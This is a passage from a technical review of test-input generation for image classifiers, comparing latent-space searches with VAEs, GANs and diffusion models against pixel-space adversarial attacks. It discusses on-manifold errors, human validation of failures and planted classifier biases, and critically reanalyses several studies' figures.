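Each of the 15 combinations began with 100 seeds. For a VAE, a seed is the code of a labelled test image. For a GAN or a diffusion model it is random noise, and the expected label $y$ comes from the class or prompt given to the generator. The search minimises

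$$F(x) = \sigma_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} \sigma_i(x)$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives class $i$. A value below zero means that another class has won. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Make 25 codes by adding Gaussian noise, multiplied by a step size $\delta$, to the seed's code.
2. Decode them and compute $F$ for each image. If any value is below zero, return the best image and stop.
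3. Keep the ten best codes. If the best value has not improved since the last round, double $\delta$; otherwise reset it.
4. Refill the population by splicing pairs of the kept codes and adding noise. Clip every number to the range observed for that generator, and go back to step 2, for at most 250 rounds.

$\delta$ starts at that range divided by 10,000 (the small step) or by 1,000 (the large step). If a GAN's codes consist of 100 standard Gaussian numbers, the values in 1,000 seeds run from about $-4.4$ to $4.4$, so $\delta$ starts near 0.0009 or 0.009. Four rounds in a row without progress raise the small step above the large step's starting value.

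On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 364 people judged the misclassified images, with two people judging each image. They chose the class they saw or said that the image did not belong to the task.

### From misclassified images to true failures

Three of the results at the large step show how much these judgements matter.

| Generator and dataset | Usable seeds | Misclassified | Valid | Valid and label preserved |
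|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, MNIST | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| Diffusion, SVHN | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Diffusion, CIFAR-10 | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 |

All three searches changed the prediction for every usable seed. The share of true failures was 36% for the first, 4% for the second and 43% for the third. The CIFAR-10 search found nine times as many true failures as the SVHN search, but a tester who counted only misclassifications would rank the SVHN search well above it.

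As in Zhao and colleagues' search, the raw counts are misleading because $F$ depends only on the classifier's output, so it also falls when a 3 turns into an 8 or the image becomes unreadable. With enough rounds and a step size that keeps doubling, the prediction nearly always changes.

A setting specific to diffusion models may also have caused some images to no longer match their expected labels. Stable Diffusion's guidance scale controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 when they generated seeds and lowered it to 1.4 for the search. They write that this choice promotes adherence to the label during mutation, but by their own description a lower value loosens the connection to the prompt, which is the only source of the expected label.

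The counts also depend on how the study treats disagreement. An image counts as valid only if both people judged that it belonged to the task. Maryam and colleagues say they excluded split votes, but they calculate their percentages over all misclassified images, so a split vote lowers the score as much as two votes against. They do not report how many votes were split. For diffusion on SVHN, 73 of the 95 images lacked two votes in favour. If 30 of those were splits, the valid share among images with agreement would be 22 of 65, or 34%, instead of the published 23%. The rule can also overcount valid images, because both people only had to see some digit, not the same one. If one read a 4 and the other a 9, the image would pass as valid although it has no clear label.

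### Fourteen usable teddy bears

At the large step, 100 attempts on teddy bears gave 9 true failures with the VAE and 46 with the diffusion model. The VAE's count was low because the classifier had already rejected 86 of its seeds, leaving only 14 misclassified images. People judged all 14 valid, and 64% of them kept their label, compared with 56% for the diffusion model.

Compression is the likely reason. An ImageNet picture at this size has 150,528 pixel values, and the VAE compresses it to 512 numbers, about one for every 294 values. The MNIST VAE has 400 numbers for 784 pixels. A blurred reconstruction of a photograph may lose the fur and stitching that the classifier relies on. The classifier is 75% accurate, so it would also misclassify some of the original photographs, but far fewer than 86%.

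The VAE's 14 surviving seeds needed an average of 1.4 rounds to change the prediction, compared with 6.6 for diffusion and 26 for the GAN. Maryam and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's smoother latent space. It seems at least as likely that the blurred seeds that survived were already close to the classifier's boundary.

Dropping misclassified seeds also has a drawback for the other two generators. If a GAN draws a clear teddy bear and the classifier mislabels it, the tester has found a true failure without any search, but the benchmark discards it. Keeping such images would require a person to separate them from bad drawings.

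### Larger steps

Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search without compromising validity or label preservation, but their counts are more mixed when added up over the three generators.

| Task | Misclassified, small step | Misclassified, large step | True failures, small step | True failures, large step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 56 | 282 | 13 | 90 |
| SVHN | 135 | 244 | 27 | 27 |
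| CIFAR-10 | 156 | 195 | 38 | 46 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 185 | 186 | 71 | 78 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 183 | 197 | 122 | 122 |

On MNIST, the large step was clearly better because the search with the small step ran out of rounds. On the other four tasks together, the large step produced 163 more misclassified images but only 15 more true failures. The SVHN total combines a rise from 5 to 15 true failures for the GAN with a fall from 15 to 4 for the diffusion model. The right step size therefore depends on the generator and the dataset, and a tester can find it only by having people look at a sample of the output.

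The choice of generator mattered more than the step. At the large step the GAN found the most true failures on MNIST (42, against 36 for the VAE and 12 for diffusion) and on SVHN. Diffusion was best on the photographs, with 37 on CIFAR-10 against 5 for the GAN and 4 for the VAE. (The paper's text puts the advantage over the GAN at up to 32 times, but its own counts give about seven.)

The benchmark measures efficiency in rounds, but a round takes far longer with the diffusion model than with the VAE. The diffusion model takes 1.9 seconds to generate one CIFAR-10 image, and the VAE takes 2.5 milliseconds. At 25 images a round, an average diffusion search at the large step takes about 11 minutes and an average VAE search just over a second. Even if a VAE finds only a tenth as many true failures per seed, it may still be the cheaper generator unless someone has to pay people to sort the results.

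### Mixing two classes on purpose

Adding random noise to a code gives little control over what changes in the image. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN that gives more control. In StyleGAN, a mapping network first turns the noise into a second code $w$, which has a separate part for each layer of the image generator. The early layers mostly control shape and perspective, the middle ones texture and finer structure, and the last ones colour.

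Their tool, Mimicry, generates an image of a chosen class and looks up the classifier's second most likely class for it. It then samples a code $w_g$ from that second class and blends it with the original code $w_0$, layer by layer:

$$w'_l = \kappa_l\, w_{0,l} + (1-\kappa_l)\, w_{g,l}$$

A genetic algorithm searches for weights $\kappa_l$ at which the classifier gives the two classes equal probability. For example, it could combine the shape of a car with the paint of a truck. Each search uses only the classifier's output probabilities, from at most 15,000 predictions.

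About 20 people per dataset marked every class they recognised in ten of Mimicry's images. The table gives average shares.

| Dataset | Shows some class of the task | Shows the original class | Shows the second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.4% | 41.7% | 28.0% |
| SVHN | 86.5% | 24.0% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 47.0% | 8.9% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 71.1% | 18.8% | 6.4% |

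Mimicry aims for the border between two classes, so the nearly even split on MNIST is roughly what it should produce, and a changed prediction on one of these images is weak evidence of an error. On ImageNet the method loses control of the content, and in 46% of cases people saw a class other than the two being mixed. SINVAD, which Weißl and colleagues ran for comparison, kept the original ImageNet class slightly more often, at 24.3%. They explain that it mostly blurs the starting picture, leaving enough of the animal visible for people to name it.

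### Truncation

StyleGAN has another setting that trades variety for realism. Truncation moves every code towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1$$

At $\psi = 1$ the codes don't change. At $\psi = 0.6$ each code moves 40% of the way to the average, where the generator had the most training examples and produces its best images. Variety falls because $w'_1 - w'_2 = \psi\,(w_1 - w_2)$ for any two codes, so all distances between codes shrink by the factor $\psi$.

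Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, 2026) measured how truncation affects test images by truncating the codes before mixing them as Mimicry does. For each seed, they looked for the smallest amount of the rival class that changed the prediction, and kept the image only if it stayed similar to the truncated original. They collected 25 images per setting. Two assessors, who did not know the setting, then judged whether each image was a valid example of its source class and settled disagreements by discussion. Because the question named the source class, a yes confirmed that the image was valid and had kept its label, so the "human-validated" images are true failures in the sense used here.

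These results are for MNIST. Diversity is the average LPIPS between the validated images, a perceptual distance computed from the features of a neural network.

| Truncation | Validated, of 25 | Seeds used | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 (44%) | 504 | 0.194 |
| $\psi = 0.9$ | 12 (48%) | 518 | 0.224 |
| $\psi = 0.8$ | 16 (64%) | 461 | 0.215 |
| $\psi = 0.7$ | 14 (56%) | 549 | 0.190 |
| $\psi = 0.6$ | 20 (80%) | 455 | 0.152 |
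| $\psi = 0.5$ | 17 (68%) | 448 | 0.143 |
| Adaptive | 15 (60%) | 161 | 0.252 |

The validated share rose from 44% without truncation to 80% at $\psi = 0.6$, while diversity fell by about a fifth. With only 25 images per setting, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 24% to 65% without truncation and 59% to 93% at 0.6. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02, uncorrected for having tried five levels of truncation. Truncation probably does increase the share, but the samples are too small to show that 0.6 is better than 0.5 or 0.8. On CIFAR-10 the share rose from 52% to 68% at the same setting. On Fashion-MNIST it was already 92% without truncation, so it had little room to rise.

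The adaptive schedule in the last row lowers $\psi$ separately for each seed, from 1 through 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60 to 0.50, and stops when the seed gives an acceptable image. Of the 15 validated images, 12 came from seeds that failed the first check but passed at a lower $\psi$. These seeds tend to lie near the classifier's boundary, so a small change is enough to alter the prediction. This schedule gave the highest diversity of all the settings, presumably because most codes moved no further towards the average than they had to.

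Merabishvili and colleagues say that the adaptive schedule minimises human effort, but they measure effort in seeds, which a computer draws, rather than in images judged. The assessors looked at 25 images in every setting. For each validated image, they judged 1.7 images with the adaptive schedule and 1.25 at $\psi = 0.6$. The schedule also did not improve validity on CIFAR-10, where it gave 13 validated images, the same number as no truncation.

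Truncation alone can also find failures. In a second method, Merabishvili and colleagues mixed in no other class and only lowered $\psi$ until the prediction changed. People validated 19 of 25 images on MNIST and all 25 on Fashion-MNIST, where the method needed only 93 seeds. These failures are odd because the classifier went wrong only after the image became more typical.

### Covering the rare codes

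Truncation concentrates the tests where the training data are dense. A tester may instead want unusual combinations of features, such as a thick, strongly slanted zero, because the classifier was trained on few of them. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) generates such combinations systematically, constructing a test set that has full input distribution coverage from the start.

CIT4DNN divides each latent dimension of a VAE into 20 intervals of equal probability. It then builds a covering array, a table in which every row assigns one interval to each dimension. For any three dimensions, every combination of intervals appears in at least one row. The MNIST VAE has nine dimensions, so there are 84 ways to choose three of them and 8,000 combinations for each choice, or 672,000 in all. Each row covers 84 combinations, and CIT4DNN needed only 14,658 rows, with one test image from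 each. The array doesn't depend on the classifier, and it works for any VAE with nine latent dimensions.

CIT4DNN targets rare inputs by restricting each code's distance from the centre. In a Gaussian latent space, this distance follows the chi distribution, so a chosen range of probability corresponds to shells with fixed inner and outer radii. The rarest setting uses codes outside the most typical 99.99% but within the most typical 99.9999%, which includes codes unusually close to the centre as well as codes far from it. If a code drawn from a row falls outside the shells, a constraint solver moves it into one while keeping it within the row's intervals. On MNIST, random sampling drew 1.5 billion codes in an hour and reached 88% coverage of the rare shells, while CIT4DNN reached 100% with about 16,000 codes in 74 seconds.

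Dola and colleagues counted a fault whenever two networks trained on the same data disagreed. For two datasets in the table, TaxiNet and Udacity, the networks output an angle instead of a class. TaxiNet contains pictures of runways for steering aircraft, and Udacity comes from a driving simulator.

| Dataset | Faults among typical codes | Faults among the rarest codes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 768 of 14,658 (5.2%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) |
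| Fashion-MNIST | 4,341 of 17,777 (24.4%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27.0%) |
| SVHN | 5,537 of 29,702 (18.6%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (24.6%) |
| TaxiNet | 1,739 of 13,504 (12.9%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17.0%) |
| Udacity | 1,567 of 26,028 (6.0%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6.0%) |

The rate nearly quadrupled on MNIST and did not change on Udacity. Dola and colleagues suggest that faults become denser as inputs become rarer. However, the results would look the same if the rare codes decoded to worse images, because two networks often disagree about an unclear image. The study cannot separate these explanations because it measured realism only for typical codes, using automatic scores and the co-authors' inspection, and no outside assessors judged the rare images. Dola and colleagues expect that codes too far out will stop producing images that resemble the training data, and they leave finding that limit to future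 work.

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* raises another objection, that rare inputs need not be the ones a particular model handles badly. This applies to any method that chooses inputs without using the classifier. On typical MNIST codes, SINVAD's guided search found 842 disagreements, while a single pass of CIT4DNN found 671. But SINVAD ran for five hours, and two passes of CIT4DNN found 1,339 in under a minute.

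### Tuning a diffusion model for each test

HyNeA, the diffusion-based method of Weissl and colleagues, tries to keep the realism of a large generator without relying on random changes to its noise. The network that it adds for each test begins as a copy of some of the diffusion model's own layers and connects to the model through weights set to zero, so at first it has no effect. HyNeA generates an image from noise and then adjusts the added network by gradient descent on

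$$\mathcal{L} = \|X' - X\|_F + \mathrm{CE}(f(X'), t)$$

Here $X$ is the first image, $X'$ the current one, and $t$ the wrong class that the tester wants. The first term is the L2 distance between the two images' pixels. The cross-entropy term CE falls as the classifier $f$'s output moves towards $t$. HyNeA therefore partly resembles a pixel-space attack, but it uses a penalty instead of a hard limit and a generated image instead of a real one. The penalty gives the tester a reason to expect that the original label is still correct, which the other latent searches in this section mostly lack.

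The method needs the classifier's gradients but few classifier evaluations. On ten ImageNet classes, it changed the prediction every time, after an average of 17 to 25 evaluations, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. The reduction in time was proportionally much smaller, because each step has to pass gradients back through the whole denoising process. A test took 64 to 98 seconds, compared with 109 to 121 for Mimicry.

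People judged that 79% of HyNeA's images still showed the original class, compared with 46% for Maryam and colleagues' diffusion search and 29% for Mimicry. It is plausible that HyNeA preserves the class more often, but the study was small. Only 20 people gave usable answers, their agreement was modest (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect), and the 46% is based on just four images. HyNeA also used a newer and stronger image generator than the other two, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the generator.

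HyNeA's equivalent of the step size is its learning rate. At very low rates, a single test could take 20 minutes and looked hardly better than one made at a moderate rate. High rates cut the time to under about 200 seconds but visibly damaged the images. Weissl and colleagues suggest choosing the rate with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images in a network's feature space. FID ranked the learning rates they tried on ImageNet much as people ranked them for realism, with a rank correlation of 0.82. FID doesn't check labels, so a rate chosen this way could still produce realistic images of the wrong class.

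## Which failures each kind of search finds

Methods that use a pixel penalty tend to find different kinds of failure from methods that use a generator. Most methods use only one of the two, but HyNeA combines them.

### A classifier with two inputs

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and all real data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$. This line is the data manifold. The true class is "positive" if $x_1 > 0$ and "negative" if $x_1 < 0$, whatever the value of $x_2$. A trained classifier computes the score

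$$s(x) = x_1 + 10\,x_2 - 0.2$$

and answers "positive" if the score is above zero.

The point $(1, 0)$ has a score of 0.8, so the classifier gets it right. A pixel-space attack looks for the shortest change that brings the score to zero. Its length is the score divided by the length of the gradient:

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.08$$

The attack moves at an angle of 84 degrees to the line and ends near $(0.992, -0.079)$. This point is still clearly positive, but no real data point has such a value of $x_2$.

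A search along the line can change only $x_1$. From $(1, 0)$ it has to move 0.8, ten times as far, before the prediction changes at $x_1 = 0.2$. It finds errors only between 0.2 and 0, because below 0 the true class changes too and the classifier is right again. If the data are spread evenly from $-1$ to 1, this interval contains 10% of them, which is the test error. These are ordinary generalisation errors, which a large enough test set would also contain.

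The two weaknesses need separate repairs. More training data near $x_1 = 0$ would correct the offset of 0.2 and remove every error on the line, but the attack from $(1, 0)$ would still need a step of only 0.10. Lowering the weight on $x_2$ from 10 to 0 would lengthen that step to 0.8 but leave the test error at 10%. Ordinary training leaves this weight at its initial value, because $x_2$ is 0 in all the training data and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight is therefore also 0. With real images, no single weight has to be large, because a vector of 780 weights of 0.36 is about as long as one weight of 10.

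### How far attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues could check this account on FONTS, their dataset of synthetic letters, because its manifold is known. They collected 4,377 successful pixel attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3. For each attacked image, they searched for the nearest image on the manifold by adjusting the transformation settings while keeping the letter and font fixed. The search almost always returned the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the attack, as it would be if the attack had moved at a right angle to the manifold.

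They repeated the measurement on EMNIST, a larger dataset related to MNIST, where the manifold is unknown. They approximated the manifold around each image with a flat space through the image's 50 nearest neighbours, and again found that attacks moved away from it almost at a right angle. They argue that this happens because training pushes the loss close to zero on real data. If the loss hardly varies along the manifold, its gradient must point away from the manifold, and PGD follows the gradient.

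*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern in vision-language models, which represent images and texts in a shared feature space. Attacks shift an image's features in directions along which the features of ordinary images rarely vary.

Newer work examines how much of image space a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed the pixels until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and computed the participation ratio of the resulting images, a measure of how many dimensions they vary in:

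$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal axis. Real images of one class had a value of about 10, while the images the network accepted had about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Part of this difference comes from the method, since the starting noise already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. But noise can keep nearly all of that variety and still become an image the network confidently labels "cat", which suggests that the network's "cat" region comes close to almost every image. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust to pixel attacks, as Salvatore and colleagues had predicted.

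In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found the direction in which the decision boundary was closest to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then the closest direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close between these directions as well, so an attacker has a large region of nearby errors to choose from.

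### Test error and two kinds of robustness

Stutz and colleagues tested how both weaknesses depend on the amount of training data. They trained five networks at each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. They attacked every network in pixel space and also on the manifold, using the bounded latent search described earlier for the manifold attack.

In "Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization", test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together as the training set grew, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. The paper concludes that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization". The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed with test error, except in networks that had trained on such attacks. This matches the two-pixel example, in which more data corrects the offset but not the weight on $x_2$.

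Vulnerability to pixel attacks is probably independent of test error, at least when only the amount of data changes. Against simple fully connected networks, the attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time whatever the test error, so the success rate alone could have hidden a relationship. But on CelebA, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the successful changes, which was just as unrelated to test error. An L2 attack with lower success rates gave the same result.

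Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance to the decision boundary much more than architecture or test accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter.

Tsipras and colleagues, among others, had argued that accuracy and robustness conflict, and offered a proof for a toy dataset. Stutz and colleagues reply that the attacker in that proof can change an input so much that its true label changes.

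### What each kind of adversarial training improves

Adversarial training usually relies on pixel attacks. Stutz and colleagues propose on-manifold adversarial training, which attacks the latent code $z_n$ of each training image instead:

$$\min_w \sum_n \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n + \zeta); w),\, y_n\big)$$

The inner maximisation finds a hard variant of each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights $w$ to classify it correctly.

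On FONTS this lowered test error considerably, especially with few training images, but did not make the networks more robust to pixel attacks. Training on pixel attacks made them more robust, but they then needed roughly one and a half to two times as much data to reach the accuracy of ordinary training, presumably because they had to learn about noise patterns that never occur in the letters.

A tester who knows some harmless variations of the data doesn't need a generative model. Stutz and colleagues also searched for the worst combination of shift, shear, scaling and rotation for each training image. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, training on the resulting images improved accuracy more than applying the same transformations at random.

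Xiao, Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison on larger datasets in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022). They ran PGD on pixels and on the codes of class-conditional generative models. The table shows each network's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
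| MNIST | pixel attacks | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| MNIST | latent attacks | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 |
| MNIST | both | 98.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | pixel attacks | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | latent attacks | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | both | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
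| ImageNet | latent attacks | 78.1 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| ImageNet | both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

Each kind of training protected mainly against its own kind of attack. Training on both gave most of the benefit of each.

Xiao and colleagues explain this with a model in which the data follow a Gaussian distribution and the classifier learns its mean and variances. Under pixel attacks, the classifier learns to act as though the data varied more than they do. In a direction with true variance $\lambda$, it overestimates the variance by the factor

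$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{L\lambda} + \frac{1}{4}}$$

where $L$ is a penalty on the size of the attack. If $L\lambda = 100$, the factor is 1.02. In a direction with a thousandth of that variance, it is 13.7. Adversarial training on pixels therefore has its main effect in directions where real images hardly vary, which are the off-manifold ones. Training on latent attacks increases the largest variances instead, because the decoder can only move images in directions where the data vary.

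### Errors on a manifold with known labels

The latent attacks in the table reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 91.8% to 3.4%. If on-manifold errors are only generalisation errors, it is surprising that an accurate network has so many of them close to the test images. Two studies in which the data distribution is fully known help explain how this can happen.

The first is *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Its data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. An attack can stay on the manifold by rescaling the point to its original radius after every step, which also guarantees that the correct label stays the same.

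In "Adversarial Spheres", a network trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres made no errors on 20 million test points, but an attack still found errors on the spheres. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 from a random point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

They also proved that this is unavoidable on such a sphere. If a classifier gets a share $p$ of the inner sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

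$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $n = 500$ and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23. The bound applies to any classifier, because in high dimensions even a small region of the sphere is close to most of its points.

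Gilmer and colleagues therefore agree with Stutz and colleagues that on-manifold robustness depends on test error. They also show that "generalisation" in this sense includes errors far too rare for any practical test set to reveal. But their manifold fills 499 of 500 dimensions, while natural images of one class seem to vary in about 10 or 20. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, an error rate of 1% would allow an average distance of about 0.5 to the nearest error, so their theorem is weak evidence that accurate image classifiers must have on-manifold errors close to most photographs.

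The second study, *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022), uses drawings of curves, and the classifier has to detect whether a curve crosses itself. A program computes the true label from the curve's coordinates, so it can recompute the label after every change to the latent code. Stutz and colleagues, by contrast, treated each class as a separate manifold and assumed that the label stayed the same.

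After training on 66 million drawings, the classifier had these accuracies:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered drawings | 98.75% |
| Latent attack, most damaging of nine sizes | 94.8% |
| Pixel attack, L2 size 0.15 | 12.86% |

The latent attack raised the error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%, and most of the errors it found were hard cases. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each drawing was from the true class boundary in latent space. About 6% of ordinary drawings were within the smallest distance they considered, compared with 53% of ordinary test errors. On average, errors from the latent attack were further from the boundary than ordinary test errors but closer than ordinary drawings. Many show a curve that only just touches or misses itself, and Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable. Errors from pixel attacks occurred at every distance, including on curves with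 large, obvious loops.

Larger latent changes were less damaging than medium ones because they often carried the drawing past the true boundary into the other class, where it was easy to classify again. The same happens in the two-pixel example, where a long step along the line passes through the gap between 0.2 and 0 and ends among easy negative points.

Kindermans and Staats then trained a classifier on drawings with random pixel noise, which raised accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. Stutz and colleagues had found random noise ineffective, probably because they kept it within the attack's own size limit, while Kindermans and Staats used noise about 32 times as large as the attack's changes to the image. On images with four times as many pixels, the defence worked somewhat less well against an attack of the same size per pixel, so it may be hard to extend to large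 photographs.

### With a learned generator

All of these studies found on-manifold errors, and those that compared pixel attacks with on-manifold attacks found that robustness to one did not imply robustness to the other. Their results differ on how common on-manifold errors are. The error rate under attack was 5% on the known manifold of curves and almost 97% on Xiao and colleagues' learned approximation of CIFAR-10.

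CIFAR-10 is a harder task, but the generator is probably a large part of the reason. A latent search over an imperfect generator also finds the generator's mistakes. Xiao and colleagues do not report human labels for the attacked images, so some of the 97% may no longer show the intended class. They acknowledge that these images can be far from the originals.

If latent attacks found real generalisation errors, training on them should also improve accuracy on real images. This training raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.1% on ImageNet but reduced it from 91.8% to 78.9% on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues found that a learned generator preserved the benefit of on-manifold training on FONTS, but the benefit was smaller on EMNIST and nearly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, which their generators imitated less well. When they used a single generator for all classes, some images changed class even after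 they reduced the limit on the code from 0.3 to 0.1, and training on these images made accuracy slightly worse.

The correlation is more reliable than the training benefit. Even on CelebA, where most of the generated faces were unrealistic, networks with lower test error resisted latent attacks better, so a tester can probably still use a latent attack to rank classifiers of the same kind. The claim that on-manifold robustness *is* generalisation holds when the manifold is known and the labels are correct, but a tester with a learned generator can't assume that each failure is a generalisation error.

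Xiao and colleagues also tried an approximation that needs no generator. They restricted pixel attacks to either the 500 directions of greatest variance in the training data or the 500 of least variance. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 12% accuracy under the first attack and 22% under the second. They count the first attack as on-manifold, which is doubtful because a flat 500-dimensional space contains many images that look nothing like the ten CIFAR-10 classes, especially if the real images vary in only about 20 dimensions.

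### Deliberately planted faults

A more direct test is to plant a known fault in a classifier and see which search finds it. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues did this with ImageNet classifiers in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They retrained each classifier on biased photographs until it used an irrelevant feature to tell two classes apart. One learned to call a building a palace under a clear sky and a castle under a cloudy one.

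Each test started with an image of one class generated by BigGAN, a large conditional GAN. Gradient steps then changed the activations in the first six of the generator's 18 layers, which control shapes and objects more than fine texture, until the classifier confidently chose the other class. The researchers looked at each pair of images and judged whether the planted feature had visibly changed in the expected direction. They ran 100 tests per direction.

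| Classes | Irrelevant feature | First to second class | Second to first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, husky | snow or grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace, castle | clear or cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen, monitor | switched on or off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver, ballpoint pen | direction of slope | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, cup | side of the handle | 15% | 16% |
| Alp, volcano | strong or weak colours | 94% | 88% |
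| German shepherd, golden retriever | tongue in or out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange, lemon | leaves present or absent | 69% | 11% |

The low figure for lemons may be due to the generator, which rarely puts leaves around them.

Dunn and colleagues did not measure the corresponding figure for pixel attacks, but put it at 0%, arguing that an imperceptible change can't make a sky cloudy. The argument is convincing but limited. A pixel attack would certainly have made these classifiers fail, but a tester could not have learned from those failures that the sky was the problem. A tester can learn this from ordinary photographs, and Dunn and colleagues used a small set of them to confirm that each classifier had learned its bias. But a tester has to suspect the sky before collecting such photographs, and the generated tests give a reason to suspect it.

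They also tested an unmodified classifier, EfficientNet-B4, and found at least 200 failures for every pair of classes. These failures did not point to simple features such as clouds. To see whether pixel attacks would have found the same faults, they gave both kinds of test to two networks that had trained on pixel attacks:

| Tests made for | Robust network | Correct on pixel tests | Correct on GAN tests |
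|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Engstrom and colleagues' | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Wong and colleagues' | 53% | 24% |
| ResNet50 | Engstrom and colleagues' | 36% | 25% |
| ResNet50 | Wong and colleagues' | 32% | 22% |

Dunn and colleagues conclude that the GAN tests reveal different faults, because training against pixel attacks did not repair them. However, in an earlier experiment people judged that only about 80% of such tests kept their label. If the robust networks were scored as correct on none of the other 20%, the 27% in the first row becomes 34% of the correctly labelled tests, still far below 56%. In the third row, 25% becomes 31%, which is close to 36%. The EfficientNet-B4 results therefore support their conclusion better than the ResNet50 results.

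### Four test generators compared

A more recent comparison shows how difficult it is to rank such tools by their failure counts. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, ran four of them on the same classifiers:

- DeepHunter applies pixel changes and simple transformations, guided by neuron coverage.
- DeepFault changes pixels to activate neurons that it has linked to earlier errors.
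- AdvGAN trains a generator to produce a pixel perturbation, which it adds to a real image.
- SINVAD searches the latent space of a VAE.

The table shows the share of seed images for which each tool found at least one misclassification. The number in brackets is the LPIPS distance from the seed, where lower means more similar.

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% (0.45) | 72.0% (0.23) | 34.0% (0.22) |
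| DeepFault | 1.0% (0.17) | 90.0% (0.61) | 42.6% (0.44) |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% (0.12) | 83.8% (0.29) | 32.0% (0.30) |
| SINVAD | 89.0% (0.29) | 52.3% (0.56) | 100.0% (0.94) |

SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is meaningless because, as Mzoughi and colleagues themselves point out, its VAE could not represent the photographs and the output included plain black images. DeepFault's rise from 1% to 90% may simply be due to larger changes to the inputs. With default settings, its average change was 0.13 on MNIST and 7.85 on CIFAR-10.

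They group AdvGAN with SINVAD as a generative approach and conclude that this group does best on simple data. But AdvGAN uses its generator only to perturb a real image, so the failures it finds should resemble those of a pixel attack. SINVAD is the only one of the four methods that searches a latent space, and it did not come first on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

Mzoughi and colleagues use LPIPS to measure naturalness, but it measures similarity to the seed image, so a natural picture of a dog that looks different from the one in the seed would score badly. Nobody checked the generated images' labels, so the percentages do not show how many true failures each tool found.

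### A malicious attacker or ordinary use

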